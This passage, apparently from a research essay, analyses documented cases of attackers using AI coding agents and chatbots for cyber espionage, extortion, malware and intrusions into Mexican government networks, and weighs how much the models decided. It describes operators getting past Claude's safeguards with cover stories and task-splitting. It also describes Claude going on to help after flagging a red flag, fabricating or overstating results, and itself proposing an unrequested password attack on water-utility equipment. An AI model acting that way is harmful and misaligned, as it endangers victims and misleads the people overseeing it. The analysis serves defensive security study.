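The number of model runs involved also matters. If a different sub-agent handled each step, the one that sorted the records may have received them with no sign that they were stolen, and the one that created the account may have had little indication that this was unusual. If a single run carried out all nine steps, it had information about most of the operation. Anthropic presents the steps as one operation and doesn't say how many sub-agents were involved.

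Even if the sub-agents had very little context, someone or something had to coordinate the whole attack. Anthropic's accounts leave open whether the overview was in Claude's context, in ordinary code, or mainly in the operators' heads. In the full report, Anthropic says that the scaffolding used Claude to break complex attacks into separate tasks, and that Claude kept its working context over sessions spanning several days and recorded the stolen credentials and the attack's progress. A run of the model with that job can hardly have lacked context. But in its web summary Anthropic says that the attackers broke down the attacks, and in the full report it also says that the scaffolding's own logic tracked each attack and combined the results.

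If Claude did see the whole operation, only the cover story is left to explain its cooperation. The story is more believable here than in the extortion campaign, because nothing in Anthropic's account is as plainly criminal as a ransom note with a deadline. But Claude would still have had to keep believing it for days as evidence against it mounted. Anthropic's explanation probably accounts for the sub-agents that scanned networks and tested passwords, but it accounts much less well for whichever runs planned the attack or sorted the results.

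If every run lacked the context, the operators used Claude as a smuggler uses a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, and the arrangements for noticing the pattern failed. If some runs had the context and carried on, the model's judgement failed as well.

### The critics' case

Many security researchers disliked Anthropic's report, and their most common complaint was that it lacked indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. CyberScoop quoted the British cybersecurity researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". A consultant who goes by Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

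The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that CISA and other governments' agencies had recently published detailed indicators for Chinese state-sponsored spying, while Anthropic had not done so for GTG-1002. Without such indicators, defenders couldn't find out whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. The technology news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

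Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham later said the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing answers the complaint for those recipients, but it does not help a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement or a reader who wants to check the story.

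Published indicators would have settled less than some critics implied. A server address in a victim's records can show that an attack took place, and perhaps link it to earlier ones, but it can't show whether a person or a model chose each command. To establish that, outsiders would need the kind of material Easterly asked for, including prompts, code samples and failures. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the case, but complained that nobody outside knew "how often humans had to intervene, or how reliable the outputs actually were". Anthropic's report gives some information on both points, but no counts of interventions or errors.

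Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing defences could detect them. Anthropic largely agrees, saying that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The disagreement is over whether it matters that attackers can now use familiar techniques much faster and with fewer people. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that models give attackers speed and scale, but asked whether this was enough to make them prefer a model, with all its limitations, to other kinds of automation. The success rate of 10 to 17% doesn't settle the question because, as SC Media noted, it could mean that the victims' defences worked well or that the approach had serious limits.

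Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the whole account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats remarks he made to Ars Technica, in which he refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". He also asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. Anthropic never claimed such a success rate, and the figure refers to the models' share of the work. But Tentler's doubt that models are reliable enough to do all this smoothly is reasonable, and Anthropic's own description of fabricated results supports it.

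The attribution to China was also open to question, because Anthropic stated it with "high confidence" in its November report but gave no grounds. Klein and Graham later cited technical evidence from the network the group used, and targets that matched the known interests of the Chinese state. Klein said the operators also kept Chinese office hours, working from nine to six, taking weekends off and remaining inactive during a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they stopped for lunch. Office hours are weak evidence, since other countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor could fake a timetable. The network evidence could be much stronger, but Anthropic has not published it, and Klein said that he could not reveal everything.

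Saade found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house, and suggested that they might have wanted attention, as a message to Washington. This is possible, but it doesn't fit well with the effort they put into hiding their traffic. Graham's simpler explanation was that they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

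Anthropic has something to gain from both the claim of autonomy and the attribution to China. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff", and TechRadar wrote that some researchers suspected an attempt to exaggerate what AI can do. The report would be rather odd advertising, since it tells customers that Claude helped spies break into government agencies and made up some of the results. But Anthropic also has political aims. In the same testimony, Graham used the campaign to argue that the United States should keep advanced chips away from China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

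### What counts as independent confirmation

Anthropic's web summary originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. A day later, in the first change to the account, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was hundreds of times too high. At three requests per second, for example, 3,000 requests would take about 17 minutes.

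The correction weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. The company says that the pace of the operation "proves" that an autonomous model was at work rather than a person consulting a chatbot. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person to type. But the pace doesn't show how much Claude decided, because the operators had written software that sent requests automatically. Software can keep up that pace whether the model or fixed rules in the program make the decisions.

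Graham testified publicly and under oath on 17 December 2025, so a false statement would have been riskier for Anthropic than one in a blog post. He also gave the grounds for attribution and the date range for detection. But he was an employee describing his employer's investigation, and the members of Congress did not test his account. One asked why detection had taken two weeks, and Graham replied that the group had hidden its traffic, split up its tasks and deceived the model. Nobody asked how Anthropic had arrived at 80 to 90%. Much of the questioning was about chip exports, immigration, electricity and quantum computing.

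In its letter inviting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) relied on Anthropic's disclosures and "public reporting" and presented no evidence of its own. Michael Coates, a venture capitalist and former security chief who appeared beside Graham, told the committee that the use of AI to coordinate the attack was a critical development even if the methods were not new. His written statement cites Anthropic's web summary for its account of the attack.

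MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that many security teams use, now has an entry for the campaign. It breaks the operation down into more than 20 standard techniques, which helps defenders compare it with other attacks. The entry classifies what Anthropic reported and is not a second investigation. All of the techniques rest on a single cited source and closely follow Anthropic's report, down to the hidden account in the database example. MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, calling the culprit a "likely China nexus" group.

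The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists 34 reports of the case, under a title that includes the word "Reportedly". These reports amount to one source because they are all based on one company's disclosure, and some introduce errors. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes the victims as about 30 US targets, but Graham's written statement from the hearing Lee was covering refers to foreign governments and global companies.

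Independent research shows that an attack like this was feasible. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025, using a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Coates told the committee about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. This research can't confirm that GTG-1002 did what Anthropic says, or that the group was Chinese.

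Later cases support the general pattern. In most of the operations in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the data to be taken. This matches the division of labour in GTG-1002, but Anthropic is the source for both accounts.

The closest thing to outside support comes from Hunt.io, a firm that tracks attackers' servers. According to thenote.app's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, Hunt.io's researchers followed traces of known attack infrastructure to 13 servers in Hong Kong and found an active intrusion campaign in June 2026. They concluded that Chinese attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate attacks that breached government systems. Because Hunt.io worked from the attackers' servers and not from Anthropic's logs,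 this is independent evidence that Chinese groups use coding agents for espionage, though it concerns a different campaign nine months later.

The most useful confirmation of the GTG-1002 case would come from a victim's records or an intelligence agency. SC Media pointed out soon after publication that no government agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations, but it has not named them.

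## Cases in which the model advised and people acted

During the period of the extortion and espionage campaigns, most of the attackers whom developers caught asked models for code, explanations or plans, and then carried out the attacks themselves. Some of these operations were as ambitious as the agentic ones. In one, a model helped with almost every stage of an attack on a country's infrastructure, and in another, a model apparently did nearly all the skilled work. The model did not access a victim's computer in either case.

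### Advice at every stage of an attack

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Chinese group that used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The group used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics (roughly, the stages of an attack) in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods. Claude wrote programs to scan Vietnamese networks, helped make password theft more efficient, analysed the scan results and planned how to move from one machine to the next. Anthropic describes Claude's role as technical adviser, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant.

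Anthropic lists no task in which Claude ran a command on a Vietnamese system. The group presumably ran those commands itself, and Anthropic credits it with expertise in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. It appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems, probably to collect intelligence. Anthropic's short account doesn't explain how the company knows about the break-ins.

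This campaign was almost as broad as the espionage campaign that GTG-1002 ran in September 2025. Guru and colleagues, in their study of banned accounts, count 13 tactics for GTG-1002, one more than the group in Vietnam used Claude for. But in the Vietnamese campaign, a person decided whether to run each command Claude produced and what to ask next, whereas GTG-1002 left both decisions to its software and Claude between the points where a person had to give approval.

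### A ransomware seller who depended on the model

GTG-5004 was a seller based in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller supplied the software and the buyers carried out the attacks, a business model called ransomware-as-a-service. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control console cost $800, and a tool for disguising malicious programs cost $1,200. The seller claimed the products were for education and research only.

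Anthropic says the seller did not seem able to program the encryption or fix faults in the product without Claude's help. It inferred this from the seller's requests, which would look much the same if the seller could program but preferred to leave it all to Claude. If Anthropic is right, Claude was more important to this crime than to the extortion campaign, whose skilled operator could probably have done similar work more slowly or with a team.

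Yet Claude made no decisions about victims. The seller chose to put the ransomware on the market, and a buyer would have had to choose whom to attack. Anthropic doesn't say how many sales were made and identifies no victims. The share of an attack that a model carries out therefore doesn't show how much the crime depended on it. A crime may depend almost entirely on a model that carries out none of the attack, or the model may carry out most of an attack that its operator could have managed without it.

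People can also act very soon after the model helps them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood Windows well but left much of the programming to Claude. Samples of his malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, which suggests to Anthropic that he may already have been using the malware against victims. He or an associate could also have uploaded some samples to test them. In either case, a person still had to release the malware, but little work remained before that step.

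### What OpenAI and Google saw their models do

OpenAI's October 2025 report covers three groups that used ChatGPT for hacking. Russian-speaking criminals developed malware, Korean-language operators worked on malware and phishing emails, and a Chinese-language group did similar work against targets including Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI found no evidence in any of these cases that its models had given the attackers new offensive capabilities. It also stated, in the Russian-speaking case only, that its models had not executed the attackers' tools, and it added that it could not verify what happened outside its platform.

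The finding about new capabilities doesn't show whether a model executed anything, because GTG-1002 also relied on familiar techniques and Claude carried out most of them. But the work OpenAI describes in the Korean and Chinese cases consists of drafting emails, writing and debugging code, and answering technical questions, so it is reasonable to read all three cases as assistance. The Chinese-language group also looked into automating its phishing with DeepSeek's model, but OpenAI could not tell whether it went ahead.

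OpenAI concluded that the people it banned were building AI into their existing workflows instead of building new ones around AI. GTG-1002 had built a new workflow around Claude a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures are mostly about harms other than break-ins. The case studies in its February report are scams, influence operations and an apparent attempt at social engineering. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two networks that used ChatGPT to write comments and make cartoons for probably fake social media accounts. Most of the posts got little or no response. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports an August disclosure about romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police officers. The lack of break-ins in these disclosures is only weak evidence that nobody used OpenAI's models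 to carry them out, since the company chooses which cases to publish.

One of the scams gave a model direct contact with victims. In the Cambodian romance fraud that OpenAI reported in February, online advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a dating agency's receptionist. It asked them what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, then sent them to a messaging app. There, human scammers and automated replies took over, and a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men for increasingly large payments. The chatbot in a small way carried out a harmful step itself, because it deceived people without a scammer typing each lie. But it followed a script, and human scammers took over before the largest demands for money.

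Google's November 2025 report likewise found that state-sponsored groups used Gemini mostly as an assistant. One suspected Chinese group asked Gemini for help at several stages of an intrusion, including with cloud systems the group didn't know well, much as in the Vietnamese campaign.

In February 2026 Google wrote that criminals, state hackers and hacktivists were increasingly interested in agentic AI, but that it had not yet seen evidence of "these capabilities being used in the wild". This is odd, because Anthropic had published the GTG-1002 case three months earlier. Google may have been referring only to tools like the one it had just mentioned, which was advertised as creating autonomous agents, or only to what it had observed itself.

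In May, Google reported that attackers still used models mostly for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. But a suspected Chinese group had also directed agentic tools at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose among scanning programs based on earlier results and tested the weaknesses they found, with little human oversight. Google doesn't say whether the group got in. It also describes North Korean hackers who automated their preparation for attacks on a large scale, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked.

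### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Some malware sends requests to a model from the victim's computer and acts on the replies. Google's November 2025 report lists five malware families with new AI features, four of which use a model while running. Google classed two of these as experimental and had seen the other two in real operations.

In June 2025, Russian state hackers used malware against Ukraine that queried a language model as it ran. Google says this was the first time it had seen such malware in a live operation. The hackers had written the requests in advance, asking for commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents from certain folders. The malware sent these requests to an openly available model, ran the commands it returned without checking them, and sent the results to the hackers' server.

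This is more than advice, because nobody read the commands before they ran. But the model did much less than a coding agent does. The hackers had already decided what to take, and Google does not describe any results going back to the model so that it could choose a next step. The model did little more than translate a fixed request into computer commands, which malware writers ordinarily put in the program themselves.

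The other malware family seen in operations steals developers' access codes, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. That could leave much more for the model to decide. If the installed tool is a coding agent, it can repeatedly run commands and use the results to choose the next ones, all on the attacker's behalf.

The experimental programs are less impressive. One was designed to have Gemini rewrite the program's own code, but its author had left that function switched off, and in its current state it could not break into anything. Another, which Google described in February 2026, obtained the code for its next stage from Gemini. Google noted that the request was not malicious in itself, and it would be unlikely to seem so to anyone who didn't know that malware had sent it. Misuse is similarly hard to recognize when a sub-agent handles only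 one small piece of an attack.

An Android program in Google's May 2026 report comes closest to an agent. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. The first public reports described it using Gemini only to keep itself running, but Google thinks its developers designed it for a wider range of goals. Google found no copies in its app store and doesn't report how many phones it infected.

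A person wanted the harm in all of these cases. What varies is how much of the work the attacker specified, and whether the model had any part in choosing the next step:

| Arrangement | What the attacker specifies | What carries out the model's output | How the next step is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, as in the Vietnamese campaign | Each question | A person | A person decides |
| Document-stealing malware used against Ukraine | Fixed requests, written in advance | The malware | The program follows a set order |
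| Android malware | A goal, which can change | The malware | The model responds to the screen |
| Coding agent, as used by GTG-1002 | Targets, and permission at approval points | The scaffolding | The model responds to the last result |

### How typical the agentic cases were

The best evidence of how often attackers let a model do the work comes from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, which automated safeguards and human investigators had found. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the summaries to the ATT&CK catalogue, yielding 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

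Malware development accounted for 560 of them (67.3%), while 54 (6.5%) had used Claude to move through a victim's network. The figure of 54 is best read as a rough sign that live work inside networks was uncommon, not as an exact count of intrusions run by an agent. ATT&CK records which technique an attacker used but not whether a person or a model carried it out, so the 54 could include people who only asked how to do it, as the group in Vietnam did. The figure would also miss any agent that did serious damage on the first machine it reached without moving to another.

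Eighty percent of the accounts used Claude Code, but it is a programming tool, and a malware author can have it write and test files on his own computer without ever connecting to a victim. Even if all 54 of the accounts that moved through networks had used Claude Code, they would make up only about 8% of its users in the study. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chatbot, only the coding agent or only the API, through which programs send requests to a model.

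### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score highly even if one factor, such as intent, is unclear. The average score was 46.8. GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least 30 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

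Across the whole study, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores. An attacker's technical skill predicted risk about as poorly once the researchers had removed skill from the score.

They attribute GTG-1002's score to its scaffolding, which let Claude chain the techniques together, run them and decide what to do next. A list of techniques doesn't show this. The explanation convincingly accounts for how GTG-1002 differed from the Vietnamese campaign, but the score is weaker evidence for it, because a state-sponsored group that had broken into government agencies would presumably score high on threat profile and impact even if it had used Claude only for advice.

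The finding that movement through networks was the strongest marker of a high-risk account has a similar problem. The 54 accounts scored 56.4 on average, nearly ten points above the mean, but some of that difference arises because the researchers' scoring gives extra weight to this kind of activity.

### The rise in risk, and who is missing

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at spotting live intrusions, accounts involved in them would make up a larger share of those it banned, even if attackers' behavior had not changed.

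The researchers also point to changes in what people asked for. Searches for user accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. They call this shift "subtle", and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. A subtle shift seems unlikely to have moved more than a fifth of the accounts into a higher category unless many of them were already close to the threshold. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a note to clients by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that phishing fell because attackers have moved on to more serious uses, but a drop of 8.6% among the people one company caught is weak evidence for this.

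Mishcon de Reya makes a stronger point about which attackers are missing from the study. The most capable ones may deliberately use open models or other providers, where Anthropic can't watch them, so the study probably understates what they do. The study included only accounts with enough recorded detail, which could bias the sample in the other direction. Someone who runs a long intrusion through Claude leaves far more to classify than someone who asks for one malicious script, so live intrusions may be even rarer among all banned accounts than the 6.5% suggests. The study also ended in March 2026, so it covers only the first few months of the period from which Anthropic drew the AI-run operations it disclosed that September.

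## Intrusions by agents reported in 2026

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code to break into Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, counts nine victims, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and the water utility that serves Monterrey. According to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), Gambit's researchers were testing new ways of observing hackers when they found publicly available evidence of active or recent attacks, including files containing long conversations with Claude about the Mexican systems. Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* adds that the material came from servers the attacker controlled.

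These files are better evidence of who decided what than anything Anthropic published about the 2025 campaigns, because they contain the operator's requests, the model's replies and the commands that ran. They may be incomplete, and Gambit, a startup that benefits from a dramatic discovery, chose which parts to release. But industrial security specialists at a second company, Dragos, examined some of the material for *AI in the Breach*, including more than 350 items from the intrusion at the water utility.

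### What the operator and Claude each did in Mexico

Gambit published its full report in April. According to the summary in SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), 1,088 prompts from the operator led Claude to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Claude ran about 75% of the commands executed remotely during the attack. SOCRadar doesn't say where the rest came from, though the operator and ordinary scripts are the obvious candidates.

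The 75% is not far below the 80 to 90% Anthropic gave for GTG-1002, the espionage group of 2025, but this operator seems to have been much more involved. The Mexican figures work out at about five commands per prompt and 120 prompts per organisation. Anthropic estimated four to six critical decision points for each of GTG-1002's hacking campaigns. Prompts and critical decision points aren't equivalent, because a prompt can simply tell Claude to carry on. Still, this operator must have spent much of the campaign at the keyboard, with Claude working in short stretches between messages.

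The operator began preparing in November and had prompts and a set of approved command patterns ready before attacking anything. The approvals presumably let Claude carry out routine steps without asking permission. If so, most of the 1,088 prompts were meant to direct the work.

The operator aimed to collect as many government identities as possible, but often relied on the models for direction, asking Claude where else such identities might be and what unfamiliar systems did. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, took this as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. The operator also ran data from 305 of the tax authority's servers through an OpenAI model, which produced 2,597 reports. The operator chose targets from a list the model had drawn up, and Simpson said the reports included plans for which internal targets to attack next.

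There may have been more than one operator. Gambit's April report describes a single person, but according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, Gambit told the trade publication Dark Reading in March that a small group, probably fewer than five people, was responsible.

### A warning that did not last

Claude objected early on, when the operator claimed to be looking for a bug bounty, a reward organisations pay for reports of flaws in their systems, but told Claude to delete the records of its activity. Claude called this a red flag and replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The operator stopped arguing and changed approach. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, Claude was running commands on a live government server.

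An Anthropic representative said that Claude occasionally refused demands later in the campaign too. Neither company has said how often it refused.

The extortion campaign left open whether Claude cooperates because it fails to notice that a cover story doesn't fit the requests. In the Mexico exchange, Claude noticed the mismatch and explained it correctly before going on to help, so the cover story alone can't account for its cooperation. It's less clear whether the run that complied had the earlier objection in its context. If it did, Claude carried on despite having seen through the story; otherwise, the objection offered no protection beyond the conversation in which Claude raised it.

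Gambit and OpenAI give conflicting accounts of ChatGPT's role. According to Gambit, the operator turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, and asked how to move through the networks and how likely the victims were to detect the attack. OpenAI said it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. Both could be right if OpenAI meant only the openly harmful requests, because a request to summarise a server's configuration looks much like ordinary IT work. But even if OpenAI's model refused some requests, it helped the attacker considerably by writing 2,597 reports on stolen data.

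### What Anthropic and the Mexican authorities confirmed

Anthropic said that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also accepted that the operator had eventually got past Claude's safeguards. This confirms the misuse of Claude but not the size of the theft. Three of the Mexican bodies gave answers in February that conflict with Gambit's findings:

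| Organisation | What Gambit says the attacker took | What the organisation said |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | It had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach |
| National electoral institute | About 13,800 voter card records | It had identified no breach in recent months |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Nobody had breached its systems, and the attack affected only federal networks |

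The denials are hard to reconcile, since Jalisco pointed to federal networks while two federal bodies had found nothing wrong. Clean logs are also weak evidence that no breach occurred, because the attacker wanted the logs deleted. But Gambit's figures also call for some caution, because models produced many of the attacker's files and Claude had often overstated its successes to GTG-1002. The figure of 195 million records is well above Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so it can't be a count of living taxpayers, although companies, duplicates and dead people could account for the difference.

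### The water utility

The attacker asked Claude to gather intelligence across the Monterrey water utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected this network to industrial equipment. The attacker had not been looking for this target, but Claude judged it strategically important, researched the product and tried a long list of passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

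Dragos says that the operator had not previously aimed to attack industrial equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to water utilities based on Dragos' findings, makes the slightly narrower claim that the operator had not explicitly asked Claude to find such systems. It also says that Claude recommended the password attempt and then carried it out. The operator may have had a chance to reject the recommendation, but neither account suggests that they did.

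The harm could have been much worse than a data theft, but Dragos has not seen AI give attackers new abilities against industrial equipment. It thinks Claude made the equipment more visible to an attacker who would otherwise probably have missed it or taken much longer to find it.

### Malware that agents rebuilt

GTG-20006 ran the most elaborate operation among the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The cyber cases in Anthropic's report do not include the Mexican intrusions.

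Security software often recognises malware by features that defenders recorded in earlier attacks. An attacker whose malware is detected has to spend time and money changing it. GTG-20006 used AI agents to do this work. The agents watched for signs that a security product had detected the group's malware, then altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer flagged it. The group could then use the new version in live operations.

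Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden of detection back onto defenders, "at least in theory", because an attacker may be able to replace a program faster than defenders can learn to recognise it. Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt a program, how long they took, or how long each new version lasted, so the case shows that a group automated the process, but not yet that it outpaced defenders.

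The operators' involvement varied with the task. In the phishing work, which used deceptive emails to get into accounts, a person stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instruction files. Inside victims' networks, Claude ran commands and collected passwords under the operators' direction, and a person chose each target. Scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

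The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, and spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software. It also broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, which let it reach guests' phones and computers. The group was particularly interested in officials and drone manufacturers connected with Ukraine.

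CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure is for organisations the group targeted, including those that appeared only in plans or reconnaissance, so the number of break-ins could be considerably lower.

Microsoft's July report on the hotel scheme, published two months before Anthropic's, supports part of this case. Anthropic cites it for the method of theft, but the evidence for Claude's part in the operation comes from Anthropic's own records. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* reports that the Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

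### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic caught several groups that it suspects are affiliates, and tracks them together as GTG-50014. The groups used different tools but similar methods. They gathered passwords and access codes on a huge scale, tested which ones worked, and used those to reach customer databases.

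One affiliate specialised in attacking companies that supply software to other companies, where a single break-in can also expose the supplier's customers. After getting into one supplier, the affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens, which let their holder act as a logged-in user, from over 40 corporate customers of Microsoft's cloud. This took about 34 hours, and Anthropic says that AI agents performed "nearly all of the work".

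Anthropic gives no breakdown behind "nearly all", and it's unclear whether the phrase covers the whole operation or just the tokens. For GTG-1002, by contrast, Anthropic published two worked examples with times and lists of steps. The number of tokens is also weak evidence, because a program can copy thousands at once without a person or model deciding on each one. The break-in is better evidence, because getting from one supplier to 200 customers means working out how unfamiliar systems fit together, which used to take a skilled person.

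In another case, an attacker used one developer's stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the victim to pay. They also claimed that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic doesn't say that it checked this.

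The criminals still decided how to turn the stolen data into money. One attacker claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted.

### Research that continued while its owners were away

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates in computing and communications. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The team used shared tools for several lines of work.

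In one line of work, agents searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. They studied a product's software, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it, and tested the code on copies of the product in the operators' own laboratory, revising it until it worked. One process yielded more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. In another line, 13 agents ran on a schedule and collected publicly accessible material, such as US military contract notices. A separate program turned this material into digests in the style of intelligence reports.

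According to Anthropic, these research and collection systems kept operating "while its owners were away". Much of this unattended work was preparation rather than intrusion, such as testing flaws on laboratory copies and reading public contract notices. The operators mostly built the systems and read the output. They took a direct part when an automated process found a way into a network or when they could get in through weak passwords.

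The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. This last theft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the operators kept their hands-on efforts "exclusively" to victims in China. If both statements are accurate, agents must have taken the Southeast Asian records with little human help, which would make it the most autonomous theft in the case. But "exclusively" may be too strong. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of Anthropic's report.

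### Stolen keys and the people who own them

Several of these groups ran their attacks using other people's accounts. Anyone who has an API key can use it, and the provider bills the account holder. Companies accidentally leave keys in phone apps, public code and websites, and criminals collect, use and sell them.

Someone who steals a working key can use the model for free, resell the access, and hide their identity, because the developer's records attribute the activity to the key's owner. A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think-tanks for a month, and the attacker's requests were mixed in with the owners' genuine ones. The activist tracked 42 organisations and gained internal access to at least 14 of them. The stolen data included the political opinions of people on a campaign platform.

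The owner of a stolen key may have been careless, but it didn't direct the attack or know about it. A developer that bans the account cuts off a legitimate customer, while the attacker can move to another key. Some owners are also robbed by the attackers who use their keys. ShinyHunters affiliates found AI keys inside companies they were robbing and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, in effect at the robbed company's expense.

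The security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign that used hijacked access to models to make nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, with large-scale financial consequences.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that used to attack hotel-booking platforms, tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys, including keys for several developers' models. It then used the same approach on about 30 AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and Anthropic says every attempt failed. GTG-50021 sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude. Its customers got a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic credentials for resale. Anthropic says all the stolen keys in the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases came from its customers, not from its own systems.

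When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account no longer leads investigators to the person who intends the harm. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse refers to a user who instructs the system to do harm. The attacker fits that definition, but the developer has no contract with them and may not know who they are, while the account holder it does know is innocent.

### What changed after 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic described GTG-1002's method as the first of its kind. Ten months later, it wrote that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. One reason is that others have published similar scaffolding that anyone can download. Attackers who use it avoid most of the work GTG-1002 did to build its own, so the human share of the effort has probably fallen, even if people still approve the same steps.

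The instructions have also become more general. GTG-1002's operators picked each victim and reviewed a list of findings before Claude tried to get in. The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave an agent a stolen password, or a broad set of targets, and left it to find out what was valuable. Anthropic observes that such an operator may not understand the systems being attacked. In the Mexican files, for example, the operator asked for explanations of systems that Claude was already working on. Someone who doesn't understand a system can't foresee in much detail what an agent will do to it, so the operator's intent broadens to taking whatever the agent can get.

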